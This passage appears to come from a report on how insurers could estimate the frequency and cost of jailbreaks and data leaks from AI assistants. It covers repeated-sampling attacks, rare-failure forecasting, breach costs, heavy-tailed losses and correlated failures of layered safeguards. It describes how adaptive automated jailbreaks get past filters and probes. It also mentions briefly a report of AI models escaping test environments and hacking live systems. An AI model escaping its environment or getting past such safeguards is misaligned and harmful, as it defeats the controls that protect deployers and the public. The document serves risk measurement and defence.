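The expected number of successes is one in every case, so the average is enough to calculate λ if each success is a separate loss, but not if the insurer treats everything one attacker achieves as a single event. Suppose the retailer has 20 attackers a year, each of whom tries one prompt 100 times, and one successful attacker in four causes a loss. The retailer should expect 3.2 losses a year with even prompts and 0.5 with uneven prompts. At the mean cost of $185,000 used earlier for a leak, the expected annual loss is $586,000 with even prompts and $92,500 with uneven prompts,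 although both systems would show the same 1% success rate in a test.

Real prompts fall somewhere between these extremes. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Each harmful request has its own chance of success per try, drawn from that distribution. For large N, the share of requests that succeed at least once in N tries is then approximately

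1 − C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter α controls how fast the remaining requests give way. With a mean of 1% and α = 0.1, for example, 22% of requests succeed within 100 tries and 37% within 1,000. If every request had the same 1% chance, practically all of them would succeed within 1,000.

To test the formula, Feng and colleagues ran three automated attacks against two models, using 159 prompts from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the share of requests for which an attack would succeed within 1,000 tries. Their predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. The usual method, which treats each request's measured success rate as exact, was off by 12.04 points.

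The usual method does badly because it estimates a zero chance of success for a request that had no successes in 100 tries. A request with a true 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of no successes in 100 tries and a 99% chance of at least one in 1,000. Laplace's rule avoids the estimate of zero, but it does not describe how much the chance of success varies between requests.

Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attacks can reverse as the number of tries increases. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single try but a higher one by the fifteenth. An insurer that looked only at single tries would have misjudged which attack was more likely to succeed against repeated attempts. The fitted α and β apply to one set of requests, one attack, one model and one way of judging success, and they may change if any of these does.

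How quickly the success rate rises with repeated attempts depends on the safest prompts. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) defines P as the chance that a reply to a given prompt is safe, so the chance that k replies to the same prompt are all safe is the average of P^k over prompts. If some prompts are almost perfectly safe, this average falls slowly, as a power of k, because those prompts still rarely fail after many attempts. If even the safest prompt has some minimum chance of failure, the average falls exponentially. With a minimum of 1%, the chance of 500 safe replies in a row is at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%.

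In their experiments, a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, moved from the slow pattern towards the fast one under attack, while the stronger GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed in the slow one. A persistent attacker is therefore almost certain to succeed against the weaker model, so its λ depends mainly on the number of persistent attackers.

### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

A test of 1,000 queries will probably miss a failure that one query in 100,000 causes, but the failure will occur in a deployment with millions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to estimate the risk of such failures from tests in which none occurred. Because a model's replies to the same query vary, a query that it refuses in a test may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. The method uses that chance, which is more informative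 than a single refusal.

The method has five steps.

1. Collect a test set of queries from the same source as the queries expected in deployment.

2. For each query, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. This takes either many sampled replies or, for one particular reply, a direct calculation from the probabilities the model assigns to each word.

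3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.

4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries with a score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, justifies the straight line for a wide class of distributions, those whose maxima follow a curve called the Gumbel distribution.

5. Extend the line. The score that one query in n exceeds is ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and reversing step 3 turns it back into a probability.

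This simplified example uses invented numbers and two points instead of ten. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between those two points, −ln p falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. On a straight line, it falls by another third of its remaining value each time the queries become ten times rarer.

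| Share of queries | Elicitation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 6.5% | Forecast |

This curve implies an average of about 1.3 failures per million queries, compared with about 0.1 from the test queries alone. More than nine-tenths of the expected failures come from queries rarer than one in 1,000, which the test was too small to include. An insurer that used the test average would charge less than a tenth of the right amount to cover failures.

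Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, on two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. For the most dangerous query in a deployment, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in deployment, 86% were. About a third of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

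The average error was a factor of about 50, much larger than those shares suggest, because some forecasts missed by several powers of ten. An insurer would care more about the chance of at least one failure anywhere in the deployment. Forecasts of that chance, made from 1,000 test queries for deployments of up to 500,000, were off by a factor of about 20 on average. When failures are rare, the premium would be off by about the same factor.

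Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specified sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other harmful answer. A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled complete replies and checked whether they contained a key piece of information. The average error for the most dangerous query was a factor of about 1.5. This is encouraging because real jailbreaks look more like this case, but the experiment covered only 10,000 queries and one model.

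Methods from two later papers would make the second step more precise or reduce the computation it needs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) measures a single query's chance of harm by sampling from a version of the model steered towards harmful replies and then correcting for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another source of such estimates and suggests using them in the forecast. Neither method changes the first step, since the forecast still requires access to the distribution of inputs after deployment, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* notes.

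### When the forecast fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from one fixed distribution, and their simulated attackers do not adapt. They leave changes in the queries to later work. The largest later test is in Schwarzer and Niekum's *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They took 85,601 prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of real people's conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

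The forecast was too low for all eleven models. At the deployment size where each model's forecast did worst, the true probability was between 5 and 246 times the predicted probability, and forecasts were not consistently more or less accurate for larger models. The test is harsh because each forecast used only 44 prompts and these multiples are each model's worst case. But the test and deployment prompts came from the same collection, so a change in users cannot explain the errors.

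Schwarzer and Niekum trace the errors to three causes. The first is chance, which on average pushes the forecast slightly too high when the line uses only ten scores. The second is curvature, since a straight line will forecast too high or too low if the true relationship bends. The third, and the most worrying for an insurer, is that the test set happens to lack a rare kind of prompt, so the fitted line describes only ordinary ones. If such rare prompts make up 0.32% of traffic, a test of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of including none, while a deployment of 891 has a 94% chance of including at least one.

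No fixed safety margin would correct this. On a similar score for one of the models, the average forecast was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and clearly too high with 25,000. Checking that the test prompts resemble real traffic overall is not enough either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their most dangerous cases. In their proof, the difference comes from a type of query that appears about twice in the entire deployment.

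Another approach is to choose the distribution of prompts and measure the tail directly. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from a defined random process and look for extremely long or repetitive replies, which use up a deployer's computing time. They keep the prompts that produce the most severe replies, generate new prompts whose replies are at least as severe, and repeat, multiplying the probabilities from each stage. If three stages each keep a tenth of the prompts and a fifth of the last group passes the threshold, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

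This needs as few as 200 evaluations, and Eshra and colleagues applied it to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The estimated probabilities changed substantially with the process that generated the prompts, so the researchers describe them as controlled reference measures and not as estimates of how common the behaviour is in deployment. An insurer could use them to compare two models under the same conditions, but multiplying them by the retailer's annual traffic would make no sense, because the retailer's customers do not write random prompts.

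### Tries and effort before the first success

Several studies in 2026 report how long a model resists repeated attacks instead of a single success rate. *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis* (Topol, 2026) uses the statistics that doctors apply to the time until a disease returns. The survival curve gives the share of prompts that have not yet succeeded after t tries. The hazard is the chance of success on the next try for a prompt that has failed so far. Prompts that never succeed still count, as cases that lasted at least as long as the test.

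Topol sent 60 HarmBench prompts to three small models, repeating each one word for word up to ten times in a fresh conversation.

| Model | Prompts without a success after 5 tries | After 10 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 92% | 90% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 57% | 48% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 97% | 93% |

If all prompts were equally likely to succeed against Phi-3 Mini, the share that had not yet succeeded after ten tries would be the square of the share after five, or 32%, but it was 48%. The hazard, or the chance that a remaining prompt succeeds on the next try, fell because the easy prompts succeeded first and left the hard ones. Each try started a new conversation, so nothing in the model could have weakened between tries, although Topol describes the early successes as a window in which the model's safeguards weaken.

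Sixty prompts and ten tries are too few for pricing risk, and the model that judged the replies disagreed with human judges in 17% of cases on a separate test. A survival curve is still useful to an insurer, who can work out the share of attackers who succeed by combining it with a record of how many times attackers usually try before they give up.

Attackers may give up because an attack takes too much computing, as well as because it fails. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures the computing an attacker needs before half of the attempted requests succeed. It covers ten models and three types of attack, allowing up to ten queries per request. Moving from the smallest Qwen2.5 model to one about 15 times larger multiplied the computing needed by 20 for the most demanding attack, but by only 2.8 for the least demanding. The least demanding attack still succeeded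 on 94% of requests within ten queries against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smallest. Within one model, the computing needed also varied about fivefold between categories of harm.

An attacker can choose the method that needs the least computation, so an insurer should look at the minimum and not the average. In these experiments, the least demanding attack on the larger Qwen2.5 model needed about 23 trillion calculations per request, which a data-centre graphics card can do in less than a second at its rated speed. At that level, a fivefold or even twentyfold difference would deter nobody. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested fairly small models and no attacks tailored to particular defences, so the computation needed against the strongest current models could be very different. To estimate the number of attempts from the computation required, an insurer would also need to know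 what attackers stand to gain.

### What an insurer can use

A single success rate on a public set of difficult prompts does not give a frequency, though it can help a deployer choose between two models. The most useful tests for estimating frequency draw their prompts from the deployer's own recent traffic, including the attacks in it, and try each prompt many times. With enough tries, the counts show how much the success rate varies between prompts, and the insurer can calculate the chance of at least one success in one try or in a thousand. Extreme-value forecasts can extend such a test to rarer failures, but they can be off by a factor of twenty or more, so an insurer should use them to set a range of frequencies rather than a single rate.

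An insurer would need the following with any test result:

- where the prompts came from, when, and how the testers selected them;
- the number of tries and successes for each prompt, including prompts with no successes;
- what counted as a success, and how often the judge was wrong;
- the exact model, safeguards, tools and data access tested;
- the highest number of tries, and the effort each type of attack required.

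The test and the retailer's logs must also define an attempt the same way. If the test counts single prompts and the logs count suspicious accounts, multiplying the tested success rate by the logged count gives the wrong answer, perhaps by a factor of hundreds. The retailer can fix this by recording how many suspected attackers there were and how many tries each one made. It can also check whether each confirmed success led to a cost. Over time, those records would supply the third factor, the share of successes that lead to a cost.

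Until such records exist, the range for λ will be wide. Suppose the retailer knows only that it faces between 1,000 and 100,000 attempts a year, and that between 1% and 10% of successes cause a loss. Even if the success rate has been measured exactly, at 0.1%, λ could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10 losses a year, and more red-teaming would not narrow that range.

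## Severity: what a jailbreak or a leak costs

The retailer's loss curve used a mean cost of $185,000 per leak and a maximum of $500,000, both from Moulton and colleagues' triangular distribution. An insurer would want to replace these figures with recorded losses. It can partly do so for leaks, because companies have been paying for data breaches for decades, but it has very little data on jailbreaks.

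### The bill for a leak

For IBM's yearly study of data breach costs, the research firm Ponemon Institute interviews companies that have had a breach. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) divides the costs into four groups.

| Cost group | Examples | Average per breach |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and escalation | Investigation, audits, crisis management | $1.47 million |
| Lost business | Downtime, departing customers, damaged reputation | $1.38 million |
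| Post-breach response | Legal fees, fines | $1.20 million |
| Notification | Telling customers and regulators | $0.39 million |
| Total | | $4.44 million |

The average cost of a data breach rose to a record $4.99 million, according to IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026). Detection, escalation and lost business made up about $3.18 million of that, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). Breaches that took more than 200 days to find and contain cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for those contained sooner.

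Leaks through a language model may be slow to investigate. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) describes a report by the insurer AXA XL and the security firm S-RM, in which S-RM's Joani Green warns that ordinary computer logs may not be enough to reconstruct an AI incident. If the retailer keeps no record of prompts, replies and the assistant's searches, it may not be able to tell which customers' orders were leaked, and may have to notify every customer.

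In 2017, attackers used a flaw in unpatched web software to take the personal data of about 147 million people from Equifax, an American credit bureau. In 2019, Equifax agreed to a settlement of at least $575 million and up to $700 million with US regulators. The breach did not involve a language model, but a company that lost the same records through an AI assistant would face the same kinds of cost.

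IBM now also reports average costs for attacks on AI systems. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026), a close reading of IBM's 2026 study, lists $6.07 million for model inversion, in which an attacker reconstructs training data by querying a model, and $5.89 million for prompt injection. Breaches through connected applications and plug-ins cost less, at $4.37 million, but were among the most common.

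The retailer cannot simply replace $185,000 with $5.89 million, which at 0.385 leaks a year would raise its expected annual loss from $71,000 to about $2.3 million. The breaches in IBM's 2026 sample ranged from 2,590 to 115,380 records, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026), while many leaks from a shop's assistant would expose one customer's order. If the frequency counts every small leak, the severity has to include them too.

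### The bill for a jailbreak

Jailbreaks have no comparable list of costs. In January 2024 a customer of DPD, a parcel company, got its chatbot to swear at him and write a poem about how bad the company was. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot and has not published what the episode cost.

The larger harm from a jailbreak often falls on someone other than the deployer. If a visitor uses the retailer's assistant to write convincing messages in the retailer's name and then defrauds a hundred people, the victims lose the money. The retailer pays only if it chooses to compensate them, or if a court or regulator requires it to. AI lawsuits are increasing, and it is still unsettled who is responsible for these systems and who should pay (EconoFact, 2026).

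Suppose the victims lose $10 million in total. If there is a 5% chance that the retailer has to compensate them in full, its expected cost is $500,000 before legal fees. If a court ruling raises that chance to 50%, the expected cost rises to $5 million, an increase that no test of the model could have predicted because neither the attack nor the harm has changed.

Some case law covers chatbots' mistakes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 because the airline's chatbot had misdescribed its refund rules. That passenger had asked an honest question, whereas someone who tricks a chatbot into promising a refund has a much weaker claim. A third party harmed by the trick has a different claim.

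*Underwriting the Agent Economy* contrasts invented refund policies in 2022 with the wrongful-death suits of 2025, and concludes that maximum severity appears to be rising. Most of these cases do not involve jailbreaks, but the rulings will also influence what a jailbreak costs.

Legislators could reduce the legal uncertainty that insurers have to price by making companies pay for AI harm whether or not they were careless. However, Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that such strict liability could harm the people it is meant to protect, because of its effect on the cost of insurance.

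### What the loss records leave out

IBM's study is the most detailed source on the cost of leaks, but it did not use a random sample. Emerging Europe notes that the researchers chose organisations by judgement and think their selection favours companies with mature security programmes. They also extrapolated costs from interviews instead of taking them from accounts, and did not test whether companies that declined to take part differed from those that agreed.

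The range of breach sizes is a bigger problem for an insurer. The Equifax breach exposed more than a thousand times as many records as the largest breach in the 2026 sample, so the sample contains no information about losses on that scale. Scaling up the cost per record from smaller breaches doesn't work either. IBM's average of $192 per customer record would put the cost of the Equifax breach at $28 billion, but the settlement came to less than $5 per person.

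The AI figures are also based on few cases. IBM (2026) said that more than 20% of the organisations studied reported a breach targeting AI models or applications. All 602 had suffered a breach, so this share is not the chance that a company will be attacked. Emerging Europe gives the exact share as 21% (about 126 organisations), up from 13% a year earlier. The most common types of AI incident each affected 27% of those 126, so the $5.89 million average for prompt injection comes from at most about 34 organisations, and probably fewer.

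Public records of AI incidents and lawsuits mostly concern harms other than jailbreaks and leaks. In *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (RAND, September 2026), Sasha Romanosky and Celine Robinson examined 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits involving generative AI. Misinformation and deepfakes accounted for 599 of the incidents (84%), and 150 of the lawsuits (60%) concerned intellectual property or how developers trained their models, according to Hinton's *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* (2026).

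That leaves 114 incidents and 99 lawsuits for everything else, from biased decisions to security failures. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, observes that companies that only use a model barely appear in these data. An insurer that took its severity distribution from the lawsuits would mostly be pricing copyright claims against model developers, which the retailer is unlikely to face.

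Insurers' claims should be a better source because they record what insurers paid, but most insurers are not yet set up to track AI losses (Hinton, 2026). In November 2026 Allianz Commercial reported that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk, while AI is not among the top 20 causes in claims data. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) explains that many AI losses are claimed under cyber, product liability or directors' and officers' insurance. If an injected email made the retailer's assistant leak its orders, the insurer might record the claim as an ordinary cyber loss.

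Michael Daum, who leads Allianz's centre for AI claims, calls the confirmed losses "almost certainly just the tip of the iceberg." That is plausible for the number of losses, but it is less clear whether the unconfirmed ones are larger or smaller. Adjusters are more likely to trace the role of AI in a $50 million claim than in a $50,000 claim, so the average confirmed loss could be higher than the true average even though the confirmed total is too low.

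Allianz is building a system that labels claims by cause across all its lines of business. Its four categories are harm that an AI system causes directly, losses from legal or governance problems with AI, attacks that AI makes worse, and outages that cost more because a company depends on AI. None is specific to attacks on a company's own model, so an insurer interested in jailbreaks would need to record more detail.

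### Heavy tails

Even complete records would be hard to use if a few enormous losses made up much of the total. The standard model for such losses is the Pareto distribution. No loss is smaller than a minimum m, and for larger amounts

P(X > x) = (m / x)^α

The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means a heavier tail. Doubling the amount divides the chance of exceeding it by 2^α, which is 8 when α is 3 but only 2 when α is 1.

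The mean loss is the area under the curve of P(X > x). The range from $2 million to $4 million is twice as wide as the range from $1 million to $2 million, but the curve is lower there by a factor of 2^α, so the area is 2^(1−α) times as large. With an index α of 1.5, each doubling of the loss adds 0.71 times as much area as the one before, and the total converges to a mean of αm/(α − 1). With an index of 1, each doubling adds the same amount, and with an index of 0.7, each adds 1.23 times as much as the last, so in both cases the mean is infinite.

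A distribution with an index of 1 or less therefore has no finite mean. The average of any set of past losses is still finite, but it keeps rising as more losses come in, because eventually one outweighs the rest. An insurer that used this average as the expected loss would charge too little, however much data it collected.

Thomas Maillart and Didier Sornette reported such a tail in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of Cyber-Risks* (2010). They studied the number of people whose data each breach exposed, and estimated an index of 0.7, give or take 0.1, which was about the same for different types and sizes of organisation. With this index, ten times as many breaches would typically expose the data of about 27 times as many people.

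However, their index is for the number of records breached, and an insurer needs one for the cost in dollars. If cost is proportional to the number of records, its index is also 0.7. If cost grows only with the square root of that number, its index is 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and the mean cost is finite. The low cost per person at Equifax suggests that cost grows more slowly than the number of records, but one case isn't enough to estimate how much more slowly.

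Martin Eling and Jan Wirfs used costs directly in *What Are the Actual Costs of Cyber Risk Events?* (2019). They took the cyber cases from a database of publicly reported operational losses above $100,000, and modelled everyday and extreme losses separately. For the extreme losses they used a distribution from extreme value theory that, when heavy-tailed, has the same tail form as a Pareto distribution. Splitting the data keeps the many everyday losses from determining the shape of the tail, but leaves few losses to estimate it from.

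Researchers also disagree about the shape of the distribution. Benjamin Edwards, Steven Hofmeyr and Stephanie Forrest, in *Hype and Heavy Tails* (2016), found that a lognormal distribution described the sizes of US data breaches. A lognormal also produces occasional huge values, but its mean is always finite. The two distributions can look alike over the range where there are data and differ greatly beyond it, in the range that matters most to an insurer.

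### The retailer's year with a heavier tail

The earlier yearly example shows how much the shape of the severity distribution matters. The retailer again has redaction in place, with 20 leakage attempts and an average of 0.385 leaks a year. Replacing the triangular distribution with a Pareto distribution that has an index of 1.5 and a minimum of $61,667 keeps the mean at $185,000, so the expected annual loss stays at $71,000.

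The 1-in-250 largest loss is the amount that a leak has a 1.04% chance of exceeding. For the Pareto this is

61,667 × 0.0104^(−1/1.5) ≈ $1.29 million

compared with $452,000 for the triangle. Yet the typical leak is cheaper than before: half of all leaks now cost less than about $98,000, while under the triangle half cost less than about $166,000.

The table repeats the calculation for other tail indices, changing the minimum each time to keep the mean at $185,000.

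| Cost of a leak | 1-in-100 largest loss | 1-in-250 largest loss | 1-in-1,000 largest loss | Share of expected loss from leaks above $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | $424,000 | $452,000 | $476,000 | 0% |
| Pareto, index 3 | $416,000 | $565,000 | $897,000 | 0.1% |
| Pareto, index 2 | $572,000 | $906,000 | $1.81 million | 2% |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | $700,000 | $1.29 million | $3.26 million | 11% |
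| Pareto, index 1.1 | $462,000 | $1.07 million | $3.76 million | 57% |

The last row has the heaviest tail, but its 1-in-250 loss is lower than in the row above, so a board that looked only at the probable maximum loss would think it the safer case. Keeping the same mean with such a heavy tail means lowering the minimum loss to about $17,000, so most leaks are cheap. More than half of the expected loss comes from leaks above $5 million, which the retailer would suffer about once in 1,400 years.

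Past losses would also be a poor guide to the mean. The retailer would take about 130 years to have 50 leaks, so suppose that an insurer has records of 50 leaks from similar companies, and that the true index is 1.5. There is a 46% chance that none of the 50 cost more than $1 million. In that case, the average loss in the records would be about $141,000, which is 24% below the true mean. A single $10 million leak among the 50 would add $200,000 to the average.

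### What a policy limit changes

An infinite mean loss does not by itself make a risk uninsurable, because insurers never cover an unlimited loss. A policy that pays at most $1 million per leak has a finite expected payout, whatever the tail index.

The tail index still affects the price, especially when limits are high. Leaks with a minimum cost of $10,000 and an index of 0.7 have no finite mean cost. With no deductible, the expected payout per leak is $109,000 under a $1 million limit, $241,000 under a $10 million limit and $505,000 under a $100 million limit, so each tenfold increase in the limit roughly doubles the payout. For the retailer's Pareto with an index of 1.5, the expected payouts under the same limits are $154,000, $175,000 and $182,000, so the higher limits add little. An insurer that sold the $100 million limit without knowing which index applied could undercharge badly.

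The retailer still bears any loss above the limit and, if that bankrupts the retailer, its customers and creditors bear the rest. The contract therefore caps the insurer's exposure on each policy but not the deployer's residual risk. If many policyholders claim at once, the insurer can still lose far more than any single limit.

### How bank regulators gave up on a similar model

Banks have tried to model rare, costly failures from their frequency and severity. Under the Basel II capital rules of 2004, a bank could use its own model to calculate the capital it needed against operational risk, which includes losses from fraud, system failures and lawsuits. The capital had to cover a year's losses in 999 years out of 1,000.

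Few banks had more than a decade of good data, so the answer depended heavily on the tail they chose. In the table above, the 1-in-1,000 loss is $1.81 million with a tail index of 2 and $3.26 million with an index of 1.5, though the mean is the same. In *The Modelling of Operational Risk* (2004), Marco Moscadelli of the Bank of Italy fitted tails to losses that the Basel Committee had collected from banks. The estimated index was below 1 in six of eight business lines, which implies an infinite mean.

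The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, proposed in 2016 to remove these models from the capital rules and confirmed the decision in December 2017. It objected that the models were complex and that modelling practices varied so widely that one bank's capital could not be compared with another's. A standard formula based on a bank's income and past losses replaced them.

This counts against using such a model to set a 1-in-1,000 loss for AI attacks, where the records are much thinner than the banks' were. It is a weaker objection to the method as a whole. Regulators needed figures they could compare across banks, and banks gained from choosing models that gave low figures. An insurer setting a premium needs only a reasonable range for its own use, and loses money if the estimate is too low. But a deployer that models its own residual risk to justify cheaper defences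 has the same incentive as the banks.

### Whether red teaming can bound severity

A deployer with no loss record can use its red team's findings to put an upper bound on some of its losses, but not all. Suppose testers take over the retailer's assistant completely and find that it can open the records of 40,000 customers and issue up to 500 refunds a day of up to $200 each. If the payment system enforces those caps, fraudulent refunds cannot cost more than $100,000 a day. An insurer can multiply this by the number of days the retailer would take to notice. Few other parts of the severity estimate have such a firm basis.

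The firmness comes from the caps, not the test. If the testers had failed to get beyond the 40,000 records, the insurer would know only that those testers failed with the time and methods they had. Companies have misjudged such boundaries before. Allianz's report mentions laboratory tests in which AI models escaped their test environments and hacked into live systems. A permission that a separate system enforces is better evidence than an unsuccessful attack, and the red team's most useful job is to check that the permission works.

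The red team can count the records exposed in a test, but not what leaking them would cost. At IBM's figure of $192 per customer record, 40,000 records would cost about $7.7 million. The real cost could be far lower if the records held only order numbers, or far higher if they revealed medical purchases or the address of someone hiding from a violent partner. It would also depend on the country, the regulator and whether the customers sued together. For a jailbreak that produces harmful text, the red team cannot measure the amount of harm at all, because it depends on who uses the text and what they do with it.

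*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes that insurers use performance evaluation scores as an input to pricing, in place of the claims data they lack. These scores can help rank deployers by how easily they fail, but to estimate severity, insurers also need to know what past failures cost. The paper suggests they could gather this information by requiring a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. If the reports recorded what the attacker reached, later insurers could compare that with the amount eventually paid and use the comparison to put a price on what a red team finds.

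## Whether defence layers fail independently

The retailer's expected annual loss of $71,000 was for a system with one control, redaction. Most deployers use several defence layers, and the usual way to estimate the share of attacks that gets through all of them is to test each layer separately and multiply their miss rates. This works only if each defence catches the attacks that the others missed as reliably as it catches attacks in general. Two studies from 2026 tested that assumption on language-model defences. In one, multiplication understated the joint miss rate almost fivefold for two defences and more than a hundredfold for four.

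### The multiplication rule and its correction

Let p₁ and p₂ be the miss rates of two defences, meaning the share of attacks that each one lets through. If both defences receive the same input, the chance that both miss it is exactly

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between their misses. This is the definition of correlation, rearranged. If the misses are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only the product p₁p₂ remains. If the two defences miss exactly the same attacks, ρ is 1 and the second defence adds nothing.

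The table shows the result for two defences that each miss 10% of attacks.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Multiple of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 1.9 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 10 |

Multiplying miss rates produces a larger relative error for better defences. If two defences each miss 1% of attacks and their failures have a correlation of 0.3, then 0.31% of attacks get past both, which is 31 times the 0.01% that multiplication gives. A deployer with strong defences can therefore underestimate its residual risk by a larger factor than a deployer with weak ones, even if the correlation is the same.

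When two defences have different miss rates, the correlation between their misses can also be low even if they miss many of the same attacks. If one defence misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 50%, ρ cannot exceed about 0.10, even if the second misses everything that the first does. An insurer should ask for the number of attacks that both defences missed, which measures the overlap directly.

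### Why separately built defences miss the same attacks

Two defences can fail together even if their builders never met and shared no code or data, because some inputs are harder to handle than others. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models this effect in redundant software, where separate teams write versions of the same program so that an error in one will not bring down the whole system.

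Applied to attacks, the argument runs as follows. Let θ (theta) be the chance that a separately built defence misses a particular attack. Two such defences both miss that attack with probability θ². Over all attacks, the average of θ² is

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the defences' average failure rates. The variance is zero only if every attack is equally hard to catch, so in practice the defences fail together more often than this product.

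Suppose that one attack in ten is hard to detect, and that each of two filters misses 60% of the hard attacks and 5% of the others. Suppose also that, for any given attack, whether one filter misses it doesn't affect whether the other does. Each filter then misses 10.5% of all attacks. Multiplying the two overall miss rates suggests that both filters miss 1.1% of attacks, but the true figure is 3.8%, because most of the attacks that both miss are hard ones.

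In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment testing whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million inputs. Versions failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, so that an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. Suppose the second filter misses 60% of a different tenth of the attacks and 5% of the rest. Each filter still misses 10.5%, but now both miss only 0.8%, which is less than if they failed independently. Buying defences that work differently therefore makes sense, provided different attacks are hard for each. This has to be tested, because two filters can look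 very different and still have trouble with the same attacks.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, ran such a test with seven safeguards around a small open model, Vicuna-7B, and repeated it with Llama-2-7B, which refuses harmful requests more readily. The safeguards were:

- a guard classifier;
- a filter for text that the model finds improbable;
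- a filter for odd-looking strings of characters;
- two probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's internal activity;
- a system prompt that encourages refusal;
- an aggregator, which sends the model several slightly scrambled copies of a prompt and goes with the majority of the replies.

The attack was an automated search that placed fluent framing sentences around each of 100 harmful requests and recombined those sentences until the model complied. The attacker knew which safeguard was in place and adapted the prompts to it.

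Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three quantities that people often treat as one.

| Quantity | How to measure it | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Same requests vulnerable | Attack each safeguard separately, with prompts made for it | Which harmful requests an attacker can get past both safeguards, perhaps with different prompts |
| Same input passes | Send one prompt to both safeguards | How often both miss the same prompt, which is the joint miss rate in the formula |
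| Assembled stack attacked | Attack all the safeguards in place together | What the deployer faces |

A tester who finds that a request can get past each of two layers separately cannot infer that any single prompt will get past both. For example, some prompts for the request might beat the improbable-text filter and others might beat the guard classifier, while every prompt that beats the filter still fails against the guard.

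Correlations between pairs of safeguards ran from 0.49 to 0.65, excluding the guard classifier, which blocked almost everything. Correlations this high do not necessarily show a shared weakness, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar correlation with no safeguard in place. They attacked the bare model three times, and the requests that succeeded in one run matched those in another with an average correlation of 0.620. Five pairs of safeguards exceeded this baseline, but by at most 0.026, which is well within the spread of its three estimates.

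Most of the correlation between safeguards came from differences in how difficult the requests were to stop. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how easily each request succeeded against the bare model, the average correlation fell 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect of uneven difficulty. An insurer loses the same amount from a joint miss whatever its cause, but the cause matters to a deployer choosing a remedy. If some requests get past nearly every safeguard because the underlying model readily complies with them, replacing one weak filter with another may help less than changing the model or removing the data that a successful attacker could reach.

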